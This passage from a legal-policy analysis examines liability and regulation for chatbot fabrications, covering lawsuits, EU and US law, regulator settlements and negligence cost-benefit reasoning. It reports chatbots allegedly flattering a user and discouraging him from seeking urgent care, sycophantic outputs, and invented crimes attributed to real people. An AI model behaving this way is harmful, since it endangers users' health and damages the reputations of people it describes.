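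Blood clots in both lungs nearly killed Winters on 13 July 2025, hours after that exchange. His doctors attributed the clots to lack of movement, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia. Winters says he lost his career and his home. Those are financial losses, but he can claim them because they followed from an injury.

He uses both of California's design tests and names hallucinated diagnoses and treatments as the main risk. But most of the defects he lists are of other kinds, such as ChatGPT's humanlike tone, flattery, memory of earlier chats and tendency to prolong conversations. A jury could find for him on those grounds without deciding whether any training choice increased fabrication.

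His alternative design also has little to do with how the model learned medicine. He says that OpenAI could have ended dangerous medical conversations automatically, as it already blocks some requests for copyrighted material. That blocking shows the company had the technical means, but ending every such conversation would also cut off people who were getting useful help. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. A rule that sent anyone with repeated fainting or dizziness to a doctor would be easier to defend.

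His lawyers chose a poor example for their argument about consumer expectations. They write that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage delusional and conspiratorial beliefs during a mental health crisis, which describes the other lawsuits against OpenAI better than his. He would do better with the argument they make elsewhere in the complaint, that ordinary users don't expect a chatbot to discourage them from seeking urgent care.

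The warning claim is stronger. ChatGPT carried a short notice that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. In October 2024, it also told Winters to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh. He alleges that such reminders became rarer as his conversations grew longer and more personal. If this can be confirmed from OpenAI's logs, he received the fewest reminders when he relied on the chatbot most.

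Winters also relies on a study in which ChatGPT Health missed more than half of high-risk emergencies. The researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for 960 responses. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, six months after his injury, so the study is only indirect evidence about the model he used.

The dispute over causation may depend on medicine rather than machine learning. Winters had dizzy spells before he started staying in the recliner, and his doctors thought that smaller clots might have caused his symptoms at home. OpenAI could argue that the illness came before the advice. He could answer that the advice kept him from getting a diagnosis while the clots were still small. He needs to show that he would have gone to hospital if ChatGPT had told him to, and his logs help because he kept asking whether he should.

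OpenAI could also argue that Winters was partly at fault, because members of his church urged him to go to hospital and his wife is a nurse. In California, shared fault reduces the award but doesn't eliminate it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors accounts of accidents involving AI, including one about a weight-loss plan, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, the juror shifted some of that blame to the victim or the user rather than all of it to the company.

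Winters was both victim and user, so he is exposed to this shift in both roles. The contractor did nothing wrong, but jurors might blame his customer for believing the chatbot. If they assign 30% of the fault to the customer, and state law makes each party pay only its own share, the developer and the website would together owe the contractor $3,500 of a $5,000 loss.

Other plaintiffs are bringing similar claims. The family in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* blames ChatGPT's advice on drug doses for a fatal overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that by October 2026, many of Tech Justice Law's suits against OpenAI were part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. Winters's claims are still untested allegations.

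### The European Union's new directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly makes software a product, including AI systems, and treats the developer as its manufacturer. American judges are still debating whether software is a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A 1985 directive that does not mention software governs earlier products. A developer that substantially modifies an older model after the deadline, perhaps by fine-tuning it, may bring that model under the new rules.

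Liability is strict, and the developer can't exclude it in its terms of service. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, its warnings and its ability to keep learning after release. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective, so the contractor could not win just by pointing to the recipe with 12 fabrications.

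He would fail before reaching that point, because the directive compensates only certain losses.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological illness that doctors recognise | Yes |
| Damage to property, unless used only for work | Yes |
| Loss or corruption of data not used for work | Yes |
| Lost reputation | No |
| Lost income without a covered injury | No |

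The contractor's lost job falls in the last row. If the accusation made him clinically depressed, he could claim for the illness and for earnings he lost through it, but ordinary distress would not be enough. If he trades through a company, the company cannot claim, because the directive protects only natural persons.

A European patient in Winters's position would have a covered injury. If he presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as safety tests and training records. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

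The court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of the defect, the court presumes causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

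The patient may not need to prove which training choice produced the bad advice. He has to link his injury to a chatbot that was less safe than people are entitled to expect, whether the cause was pretraining, fine-tuning or a missing safeguard. That is much easier than the contractor's attempt to separate 13 avoidable fabrications from 12 others.

Developers still have a serious argument, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a health column in the newspaper *Krone* that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

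A developer would say that its chatbot, like the newspaper, supplies only information. The patient would answer that the newspaper was just paper carrying someone else's advice, whereas the chatbot is software that generated the advice, and the directive makes software a product. His reading seems better, because software often does harm through what it tells people, as when a medical program calculates the wrong dose. But the Court of Justice has not applied the new directive to a chatbot, so he might still lose.

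Developers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence will rarely help with fabrication in general, which researchers have documented for years, but it might with an unexpected side effect of a new training method.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

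The contractor would have gained more from a separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 and the EU later abandoned. It covered claims based on fault under national law. National law defines the losses in such claims, so those losses could have included harm to reputation.

The proposal addressed the problem of linking a developer's carelessness to one output. A court could presume the link if the claimant showed that the developer had breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. A home-repair chatbot would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk categories, and for such systems the presumption applied only where the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. The contractor's 52% might have been enough to trigger the presumption. He would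 still have had to prove the breach without much help, because the proposal's disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems.

Industry groups objected that the proposal would duplicate the new product rules and add uncertainty. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew the proposal that October. European claimants therefore still depend on national law for harm to reputation.

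### American bills

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill as introduced also counts financial and reputational injury as harm, which would remove the contractor's biggest obstacle in product law. The constitutional limits would remain, since Congress cannot override the First Amendment's fault requirement.

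Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed nearly the opposite in her RISE Act of June 2025. It would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish specified information about their models. Under the bill, the lawyers in *Mata* would have remained responsible for checking their citations. The contractor's customer is not a professional, so the bill would not stop a claim like his.

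Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring then, so a reintroduced AI LEAD Act would need another leading Democratic sponsor.

A more modest California law, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and fault. In the contractor's case, the developer could not make that argument, but the contractor would still have to show that a different design would have prevented the harm.

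Dickinson opposes technology-specific statutes in general because he expects large companies to shape them and fears they will outlast the technology they describe. For a patient with a physical injury, existing law may well be adequate once courts decide whether a chatbot is a product. In the contractor's case, a court hearing a product liability claim would rightly examine how the chatbot was trained, but it could not compensate him for his kind of loss. Without a new statute, he would do better to use the design evidence in a defamation claim.

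## What regulators have done about false output

A regulator can act before anyone proves a loss, and it doesn't have to connect a particular false sentence to a particular training choice. In the contractor's case, it could compare the 25 fabrications per 1,000 answers with the 12 that the other training recipe would have produced, without determining whether the sentence about the contractor was one of the avoidable 13. But regulators have mostly pursued simpler theories: that a company exaggerated its product's accuracy, failed to warn users, or mishandled personal data.

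### Exaggerated accuracy

American consumer-protection law prohibits companies from making deceptive claims about their products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal rule, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. They must show that a claim was likely to mislead customers about something important, but they don't have to show that it injured anyone.

The best-known case about a fabrication rate involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patient records. On 18 September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement over the company's accuracy claims, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Pieces had claimed a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and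 a rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000, according to Healthcare Dive. The two figures are equal, so a hospital could not tell what either one measured without knowing how Pieces defined "critical" and "severe".

A rate that low is hard to verify. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. Pieces had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Even at the advertised limit, about 54 of those would have contained a severe hallucination.

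Texas alleged that the hallucination rates advertised by Pieces, a health care AI company, were "likely inaccurate" and might have violated the state's deceptive-practices law. Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly define any accuracy metric it advertises, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. The agreement runs for five years, though the attorney general can end it after one year at the company's request. Pieces paid nothing and denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was accurate and was the "sole focus" of the agreement, so the case did not depend on how Pieces had trained its models.

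The FTC has brought several cases about what AI products can do. Three of them bear on false output.

| Company | FTC's allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the output was as good as a lawyer's | Payment of $193,000; final order in February 2025 |
| Workado | It advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but a test on general text found 53% | Final order in August 2025 requiring evidence for such claims |
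| Rytr | Its writing tool produced customer reviews containing invented details | Ban on selling the review tool in December 2024; the FTC set the order aside a year later |

The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned its model to classify only academic writing, while telling customers it had used a much wider range of text. The training was part of the evidence, but the alleged violation was false advertising. Workado could have sold the same model lawfully with an accurate description.

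Rytr is closer to the contractor's case because the FTC objected to the invented text itself. It argued that supplying a tool for writing detailed fake reviews was unfair to the people who would read them. But the users had asked for reviews, so the complaint concerned the tool's purpose more than how often the model fabricated. When the FTC set the order aside, it said the complaint had not met the legal requirements and the order burdened AI innovation.

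These cases would help the contractor only if the developer had made a claim about accuracy. A regulator would have a straightforward case if, for example, the developer had advertised that 99% of its answers were free of fabrications while its own tests showed 97.5%. Even then, a developer can comply with this kind of order by withdrawing the claim and leaving the model unchanged.

### Missing warnings

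Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in April 2025 for not telling users clearly enough that its models could produce false information. According to AGCM (2025), DeepSeek already displayed the line "Generated by AI, for reference only" under the input box and a similar line in answers on sensitive subjects. Both were in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

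DeepSeek replied that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that it was already reducing them with better training data and retrieval. It then offered commitments, which the AGCM accepted on 16 December 2025. DeepSeek must now display a permanent notice in Italian telling users to check every answer because it may contain inaccuracies. It must also repeat the notice on the sign-up page, add another to answers about medicine, law and finance, and translate its terms of service.

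DeepSeek also promised to change how it trains its models. In DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the company lists three measures that affect fabrication directly:

- filtering low-quality text out of the pretraining data
- fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs written to reduce hallucinations
- using a reward model that penalises hallucinations during reinforcement learning

These promises are legally binding. If DeepSeek breaks them, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated breaches it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. The penalties make this the clearest case so far of a regulator making a training method enforceable.

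The promises would be hard to enforce. DeepSeek set no target for its hallucination rate and named no test to measure it. It described some of the work as already done, saying it "has built" the question-and-answer pairs and "has optimised" the reward model. It also did not say how the reward model would score "I don't know". A developer could adopt all three measures and still reward a confident guess about a private person, because a rater or reward model often cannot identify such a guess as false.

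The AGCM considered DeepSeek's new warnings sufficient to answer its complaint and welcomed the promised technical work on training as an addition. It closed the case without finding a violation, so it never decided whether DeepSeek's earlier training had been inadequate.

AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) announced on 30 April that two similar cases had ended the same way, with the French developer Mistral and the company behind NOVA AI agreeing to improve their warnings. NOVA AI gives users access to several chatbots through a single app, and its operator agreed to make clear that the app does not combine or process their answers. DeepSeek is the only one of the three companies for which the AGCM mentions a commitment to invest in reducing hallucinations.

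The DeepSeek case also caused a dispute over which Italian regulator was responsible. The communications authority, AGCOM, argued that the chatbot worked like a search engine and came under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AGCM disagreed, partly because Google and DeepSeek responded differently when its staff typed "Hi, how are you?" Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how they were. AGCOM reserved the right to bring its own case, so a developer that satisfies one regulator may still have to answer to another.

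Warnings help users but do little for the people a chatbot describes. The AGCM asked whether consumers could make an informed choice about using the service, but the contractor was not using it.

### The right to accurate personal data

Data-protection law is more useful to the contractor because it protects the person described. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable living person, including false information. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate for the purpose it uses them for. People can demand a correction under Article 16 and, in some cases, deletion under Article 17.

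These rules apply to a fabrication only if it looks like a claim about a real person. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Jansen argues that this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. A short story in which the contractor goes to prison might fall outside the GDPR, but an answer to a customer's question about his reliability would not.

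A task force of European data-protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that OpenAI had to warn users about unreliable output, but that doing so did not excuse the company from the accuracy rule. The warnings that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would therefore not be a complete defence in Europe. Developers can argue that a language model's purpose is to generate plausible text, not to provide accurate facts. The task force accepted that OpenAI processed data to train its model and not necessarily to give accurate information, but it thought users would probably take the answers as accurate anyway.

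Article 82 of the GDPR also gives people a right to compensation for financial and non-financial harm. This could cover the contractor's lost job and damaged reputation, neither of which the EU's product liability directive covers. He would have to prove that the developer violated the GDPR and that the violation caused his loss. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the company is then presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise, so the developer, which has the training records, would have to show that it had taken proper care.

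### Why a model is hard to correct

A language model has no entry for the contractor that its developer could find and change, as a company could in a customer database. Each of the model's parameters contributes to many answers, and the accusation may appear in one conversation and not in the next. If the accusation is a fabrication, there may also be nothing to delete from the training data, because no document contained it.

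The developer can fine-tune the model on examples with the right answer. That may correct its answer to "Was he convicted of fraud?" but not to "Is he reliable?" It may also alter answers about people with similar names, through the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found.

Fine-tuning also makes a false statement less likely but may not eliminate it. For example, the accusation might appear in 40 of 10,000 runs before the correction and 5 afterwards. The GDPR requires the developer to rectify inaccurate data, but regulators have not said how rare a false statement must become before it counts as rectified.

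OpenAI told Italy's data-protection authority at a hearing on 11 April 2024 that it fine-tunes the model to correct inaccuracies where possible. Otherwise, it filters the output, which keeps the false information from appearing but does not supply a correct answer.

At the same hearing, OpenAI described a privacy measure that may make fabrication more likely. It said that it removes duplicates from its training data so that the model learns only from information that appears several times on the web, with the aim of processing less data about ordinary people. But a model that has seen less about someone is more likely to get facts about that person wrong if it answers at all, so the measure protects people like the contractor only if the developer also trains the model to abstain. OpenAI said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people. That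 should help, although a customer who asks whether a tradesman is reliable may not seem to be requesting such information.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian group noyb, which brings privacy cases on behalf of individuals, has filed two complaints about false statements by ChatGPT. The first, from April 2024, concerned an unnamed public figure who asked ChatGPT for his birthday and repeatedly got wrong answers. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb objected that the chatbot did not tell users it lacked the information, and said OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the data on the grounds that correction was impossible.

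This complaint has small consequences, but it is closely related to the question of training. Kalai and colleagues used a birthday as an example of a fact that a model will guess when its training rewards guessing. If the model had answered "I don't know", noyb would have had no false date to complain about.

The second complaint is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public profile, asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and gone to prison. It mixed these inventions with details that resembled his real life. In March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian data-protection authority that OpenAI had violated the accuracy rule. By then, a newer version of ChatGPT searched the web when asked about people and no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb argued that the false data might remain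 in the model.

In Holmen's case, noyb has made the unusual request that the authority order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it no longer produces inaccurate results. Taken literally, the second demand is impossible to meet, because fine-tuning can reduce fabrication in a general-purpose chatbot but not eliminate it. An order to train the model to decline to answer questions about private people would be more realistic, and OpenAI could measure whether it had complied.

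Neither complaint has produced a published decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an office in the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country where that office is, and OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Dublin. The Norwegian authority passed Holmen's case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), and noyb still lists it as pending, 20 months after filing. The Austrian case also went to Ireland. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the case reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025 and was still pending late that year.

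The DPC may never rule on accuracy in either case. It can close a complaint if the parties reach an agreement, as it did with a Dutch complaint against OpenAI that took 19 months (Data Protection Commission, 2025). A settlement might satisfy Holmen, but other developers would not learn from it what the law requires. The DPC's September 2026 report on AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026), has sections on transparency, legal basis, children and the right to object, but none on accuracy.

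### Italy's annulled fine

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, came closest to deciding the accuracy question. In March 2023 it stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT gave false information about people. It lifted the ban the next month on several conditions, including that OpenAI let people correct inaccurate data about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible.

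In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million for failures involving a data leak, the legal basis for training, information given to the public, age checks and a publicity campaign the Garante had ordered. The decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), does not include the accuracy rule among the violations. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) does include it in an opening list of violations, and press accounts often connect the fine with ChatGPT's errors.

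The Garante had also charged OpenAI with violating the accuracy rule, and it collected a good deal of evidence. OpenAI described how it filtered unreliable websites out of its pretraining data and used human feedback to make false answers less likely. It cited a November 2023 study in which its models had some of the lowest hallucination rates among the leading services. It also said a language model could not be completely accurate.

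The Garante did not decide whether these efforts were enough. It considered inaccuracy a problem that was still continuing on 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority became responsible for OpenAI, so it sent that part of the case to Dublin. It kept the charges it thought concerned completed violations.

A court in Rome rejected that distinction on 18 March 2026 and annulled the whole decision. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali was entitled to open the case in January 2024 but should have transferred all of it to Ireland in February 2024. The court did not examine OpenAI's other objections, including those about the size of the fine and the legal basis for training. The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

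The annulment therefore does not settle whether OpenAI complied with the GDPR. A commentator at the Cross-Border Data Forum had questioned the size of the fine but found the violations hard to dispute. The judgment changed little on accuracy, because the Garante had already passed that charge to the Irish DPC. The DPC now has the Italian evidence about training as well as noyb's two complaints, so it is better placed than any other regulator to decide how far the accuracy rule applies to fine-tuning.

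Canadian regulators got further with a similar investigation. On 6 May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws when it developed and launched ChatGPT. Accuracy was one of seven issues in their report, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026). Dataconomy reports that OpenAI promised to clarify within six months how users can challenge the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. This promise should make complaints easier, but it does not require OpenAI to train its models differently.

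### American investigations

In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for information that asked about complaints that ChatGPT had made false or disparaging statements about real people, what OpenAI had done to prevent such statements, and how it trained and refined its models. The FTC was investigating whether the company had harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. The contractor's problem fits that description well. But a demand for information does not accuse a company of wrongdoing, and the FTC announced no finding on the subject in the following two years.

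In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They were mainly concerned about chatbots that encouraged users' delusions or self-harm, though their definition also covered false and misleading answers. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and procedures for reporting incidents, and warned that the companies might already be violating state law. The letter imposed no penalty and contained no finding about how any company trained its models.

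### Could a training method itself be the violation?

None of these authorities has found that a company broke the law by fine-tuning a model in a way that increased fabrication. Regulators have ordered companies to delete models, but because of how the companies obtained or used data. In 2021, for example, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models because the company had deceived people about how it used their photos. European data-protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that they could order a developer to delete a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

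Existing law might still allow such a finding. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to design their systems to comply with data-protection principles, including accuracy, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The Garante applied Article 25 to OpenAI's missing age checks, and a regulator could apply it to a training reward that gave no credit for "I don't know". The regulator would argue that the developer knew of a feasible training method that produced 12 fabrications per 1,000 answers and chose the one that produced 25.

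In the United States, the FTC can prohibit unfair practices even when a company has made no false claim. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The contractor could not have avoided his injury, because he wasn't using the chatbot and didn't know what it would say. Whether the injury was substantial would depend on how often such accusations cost people work. As a benefit to consumers, the developer would point to the 60 questions per 1,000 that the other recipe left unanswered. The FTC's retreat in Rytr suggests it would currently be reluctant to bring such a case.

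Developers have a reasonable objection to both theories. A regulator that prohibits a training method makes an engineering decision for a whole product, and it may know less than the developer about how that will affect answers to other questions. It could also lock in a method that research soon improves on. A regulator could answer much of this objection by requiring a result instead, such as a maximum rate of false accusations against private people on a stated test, and letting the developer choose how to achieve it. DeepSeek's commitments specify methods but no measurable result, so DeepSeek could carry out every step without showing that its models fabricate less.

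## How much care a developer should owe

No regulator has set a maximum fabrication rate, so American judges and juries decide in each lawsuit how much care is enough. In a negligence case, that depends on what harm the developer should have foreseen and what preventing it would have cost.

### From a known risk to a careless choice

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, call AI falsehoods a "foreseeable engineering risk". They built a very simple model of attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier words when a language model picks the next one. They chose short lists of numbers to represent four kinds of text: case facts, sound legal argument, an unsettled legal question and fabrication. Given a prompt based on *Mata*, the model repeated facts for two steps, produced sound argument for six, and then switched to an invented case. Anyone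 with the numbers could have calculated the switch in advance.

This is weak evidence about real chatbots. The simple model always picks the top-scoring option, whereas chatbots usually pick partly at random. Repeating the arithmetic without the unsettled question, which the paper names as the main trigger, makes the fabrication appear after two sound steps instead of six. With the chosen numbers, the sound argument pulls the text towards fabrication. The model also doesn't represent training choices, so it can't be used to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

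A developer can foresee fabrication just by reading the court decisions in Charlotin's database. Restrepo and colleagues direct most of their argument at lawyers, who can no longer say that an invented case surprised them. They say only that claims against AI vendors may become viable later.

Some scholars doubt that a developer can foresee enough to be responsible. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for harm by a learning machine whose behaviour its manufacturer could not predict. Krook writes mainly about crimes, which often require intent, but negligence requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. Nguyen and colleagues taught mock jurors to check this by imagining someone else doing the same thing at another time and place, and asking whether a similar harm would be foreseeable.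 The contractor's case meets this test, because another developer who fine-tuned a chatbot without rewarding "I don't know" could expect it to make false accusations against other tradesmen.

A developer can foresee a harm without being careless about it, just as every carmaker knows that some of its cars will crash. To show carelessness, the contractor has to connect what the developer knew to something it should have done. A developer that knows chatbots make things up has a reason to warn users and answer complaints. If it also knew that its own chatbot invented crimes, it had a reason to check accusations before releasing them. The most damaging knowledge would be a test result showing that the other training recipe led to fewer fabrications, because that bears directly on the disputed choice.

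The engineers' sincere belief that the higher rate was acceptable would not be a defence. Dickinson cites *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man ignored repeated warnings that his haystack might catch fire. The court judged him by what a person of ordinary prudence would have done rather than by his own opinion of the risk.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Under Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

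burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose the contractor's chatbot gives a million answers a year. The other recipe would prevent 13,000 fabrications and leave 60,000 more questions unanswered. The dollar figures and harm rates below are invented and differ from those in the earlier design-defect example. Retraining costs $100,000, a lost answer costs a customer $1, and a fabrication that does serious harm costs its subject $20,000.

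| Per million answers | 1 in 1,000 fabrications does serious harm | 1 in 2,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms prevented | 13 | 6.5 |
| Value of preventing them | $260,000 | $130,000 |
| Retraining | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Lost answers | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total burden | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Is rejecting the recipe negligent? | Yes | No |

The result changes at about 1 in 1,625. Nobody has measured the real figure for any chatbot, and that uncertainty would hurt a plaintiff who must prove carelessness. The cost of lost answers matters less. As many as 13,000 of the 60,000 lost answers might have been fabrications, which nobody would miss, but excluding them lowers the burden only to $147,000 and changes neither result.

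The size of the business matters more. The developer pays for retraining once, while the other costs and benefits grow with every answer. If 1 in 2,000 fabrications does serious harm, the recipe's benefit exceeds the value of the lost answers by $70,000 per million answers, which covers the cost of retraining after about 1.4 million answers. If 1 in 1,000 does, that takes only 500,000 answers. A popular chatbot's developer could therefore be negligent for rejecting a recipe that a small competitor could reasonably reject. If fewer than about 1 in 4,300 fabrications did serious harm, the value of the lost answers would exceed the benefit, and the recipe would not be justified at any volume.

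One precaution can also reduce the benefit of another. Suppose the developer already withholds accusations of crime that lack a supporting document, and this prevents half the serious harms under either recipe. At 1 in 1,000, the other recipe would prevent only 6.5 more serious harms, worth $130,000, and the developer could reasonably reject it. A court that considered only the training recipe could blame a developer that had protected the same people at lower cost.

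Developers may point out that their competitors train models in much the same way. Hand rejected that as a complete defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that had no working radios to receive storm warnings. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices. Dickinson finds the same principle in a 1905 treatise on lifts, which described industry custom as relevant but not decisive. Most of the field's standard tests give no credit for abstaining, but that doesn't make it reasonable to reward a model the same way.

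One weakness of Hand's test is that it lets small benefits to many customers outweigh a large loss to someone who never used the chatbot. The contractor gets nothing from the 60,000 extra answers, which is one reason some scholars would make the developer pay even when its choice was reasonable.

### Four possible rules

Legislatures and courts could keep ordinary negligence, impose strict liability, hold developers liable only after a complaint, or protect developers that follow an approved practice. These rules differ in who bears the losses. At 1 in 1,000, the disputed training recipe causes $500,000 of serious harm per million answers, compared with $240,000 for the other recipe.

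| Rule | Who bears the $500,000 if the developer keeps the disputed recipe? | Who bears the $240,000 if it switches? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer, if victims can prove their cases | The victims |
| Strict liability | The developer | The developer |
| Liability after notice | The victims, except for repeats after a complaint | The same |
| Safe harbour | The victims, if the recipe follows the approved practice | The victims, if the recipe follows the approved practice |

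Dickinson defends ordinary negligence and the rest of the existing common law. He thinks courts can adapt old rules to cases where the AI's workings are obscure. One such rule is *res ipsa loquitur*, under which a court presumes carelessness if an accident ordinarily happens only when someone has been careless. The classic case involved a barrel that fell from a flour dealer's window onto a pedestrian. A court took a similar approach when it let litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed, although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software fault. The rule would probably not help the contractor. Even the better recipe produces 12 fabrications per 1,000 answers, so a single fabrication doesn't suggest carelessness.

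Dickinson also discusses a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, who would call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing the same task. A court could apply this standard without examining how the developer trained the model, which would save the contractor a lot of money but make his best evidence irrelevant. If the average were 30 harmful errors and this chatbot made 25, the developer would win even though the chatbot could easily have made only 12.

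Strict liability has prominent supporters. Weil (2024) argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that creators of frontier models, the most capable ones, should pay for any harm those models cause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, asked the EU to adopt strict liability for general-purpose AI because providers know much more about their systems than claimants and courts do. Nguyen and colleagues quote the California judge Roger Traynor, who wrote in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. In the running example, covering the remaining $240,000 of harm would add 24 cents to the cost of each answer.

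The Future of Life Institute has since proposed a much narrower rule for frontier models. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, treats frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting with explosives. This applies only when an AI model causes catastrophic harm, so the contractor's lost job would not qualify.

A practical drawback of strict liability for fabrication is that the developer pays for false answers but may not pay for missing ones. At 1 in 2,000, keeping the disputed recipe would cost the developer $250,000 in damages, while switching would cost $100,000 for retraining and $120,000 in damages. The developer would switch to save $30,000, but its customers would lose $60,000 worth of answers, leaving everyone together $30,000 worse off. A developer that feared losing customers would take some of their loss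 into account. In the United States, constitutional limits on strict liability for false speech are a further obstacle.

Google wanted the Munich court to hold it liable for its AI Overviews only after notice, by analogy with ordinary search results. That rule is cheap to follow and easy to understand. However, it creates no liability for the first false statement, so a developer facing this rule alone would have good reason to set up a system for handling complaints but almost none to choose the better training recipe. Dickinson's approach avoids that problem by also making developers liable for defective designs.

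Under a safe harbour, a developer that follows a set practice cannot be sued, or is harder to sue. Senator Lummis's RISE Act is an example. VentureBeat reports that she presented it as reciprocal, with developers being transparent and professionals using their own judgment. A similar law could protect developers that reward models for abstaining and test the result, giving these developers legal certainty before they spend money on training. But the set practice could soon be out of date. Dickinson's history of lifts includes early laws that specified details such as rope strength and operator licensing.

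Negligence, combined with a duty to act on complaints, seems the best of these rules for false statements about people. It lets courts consider the value of a chatbot's answers as well as the harm, and it makes the developer's training records relevant. The case for strict liability is stronger when a chatbot causes physical injury, because American law already accepts versions of it there and the free-speech objection is weaker.

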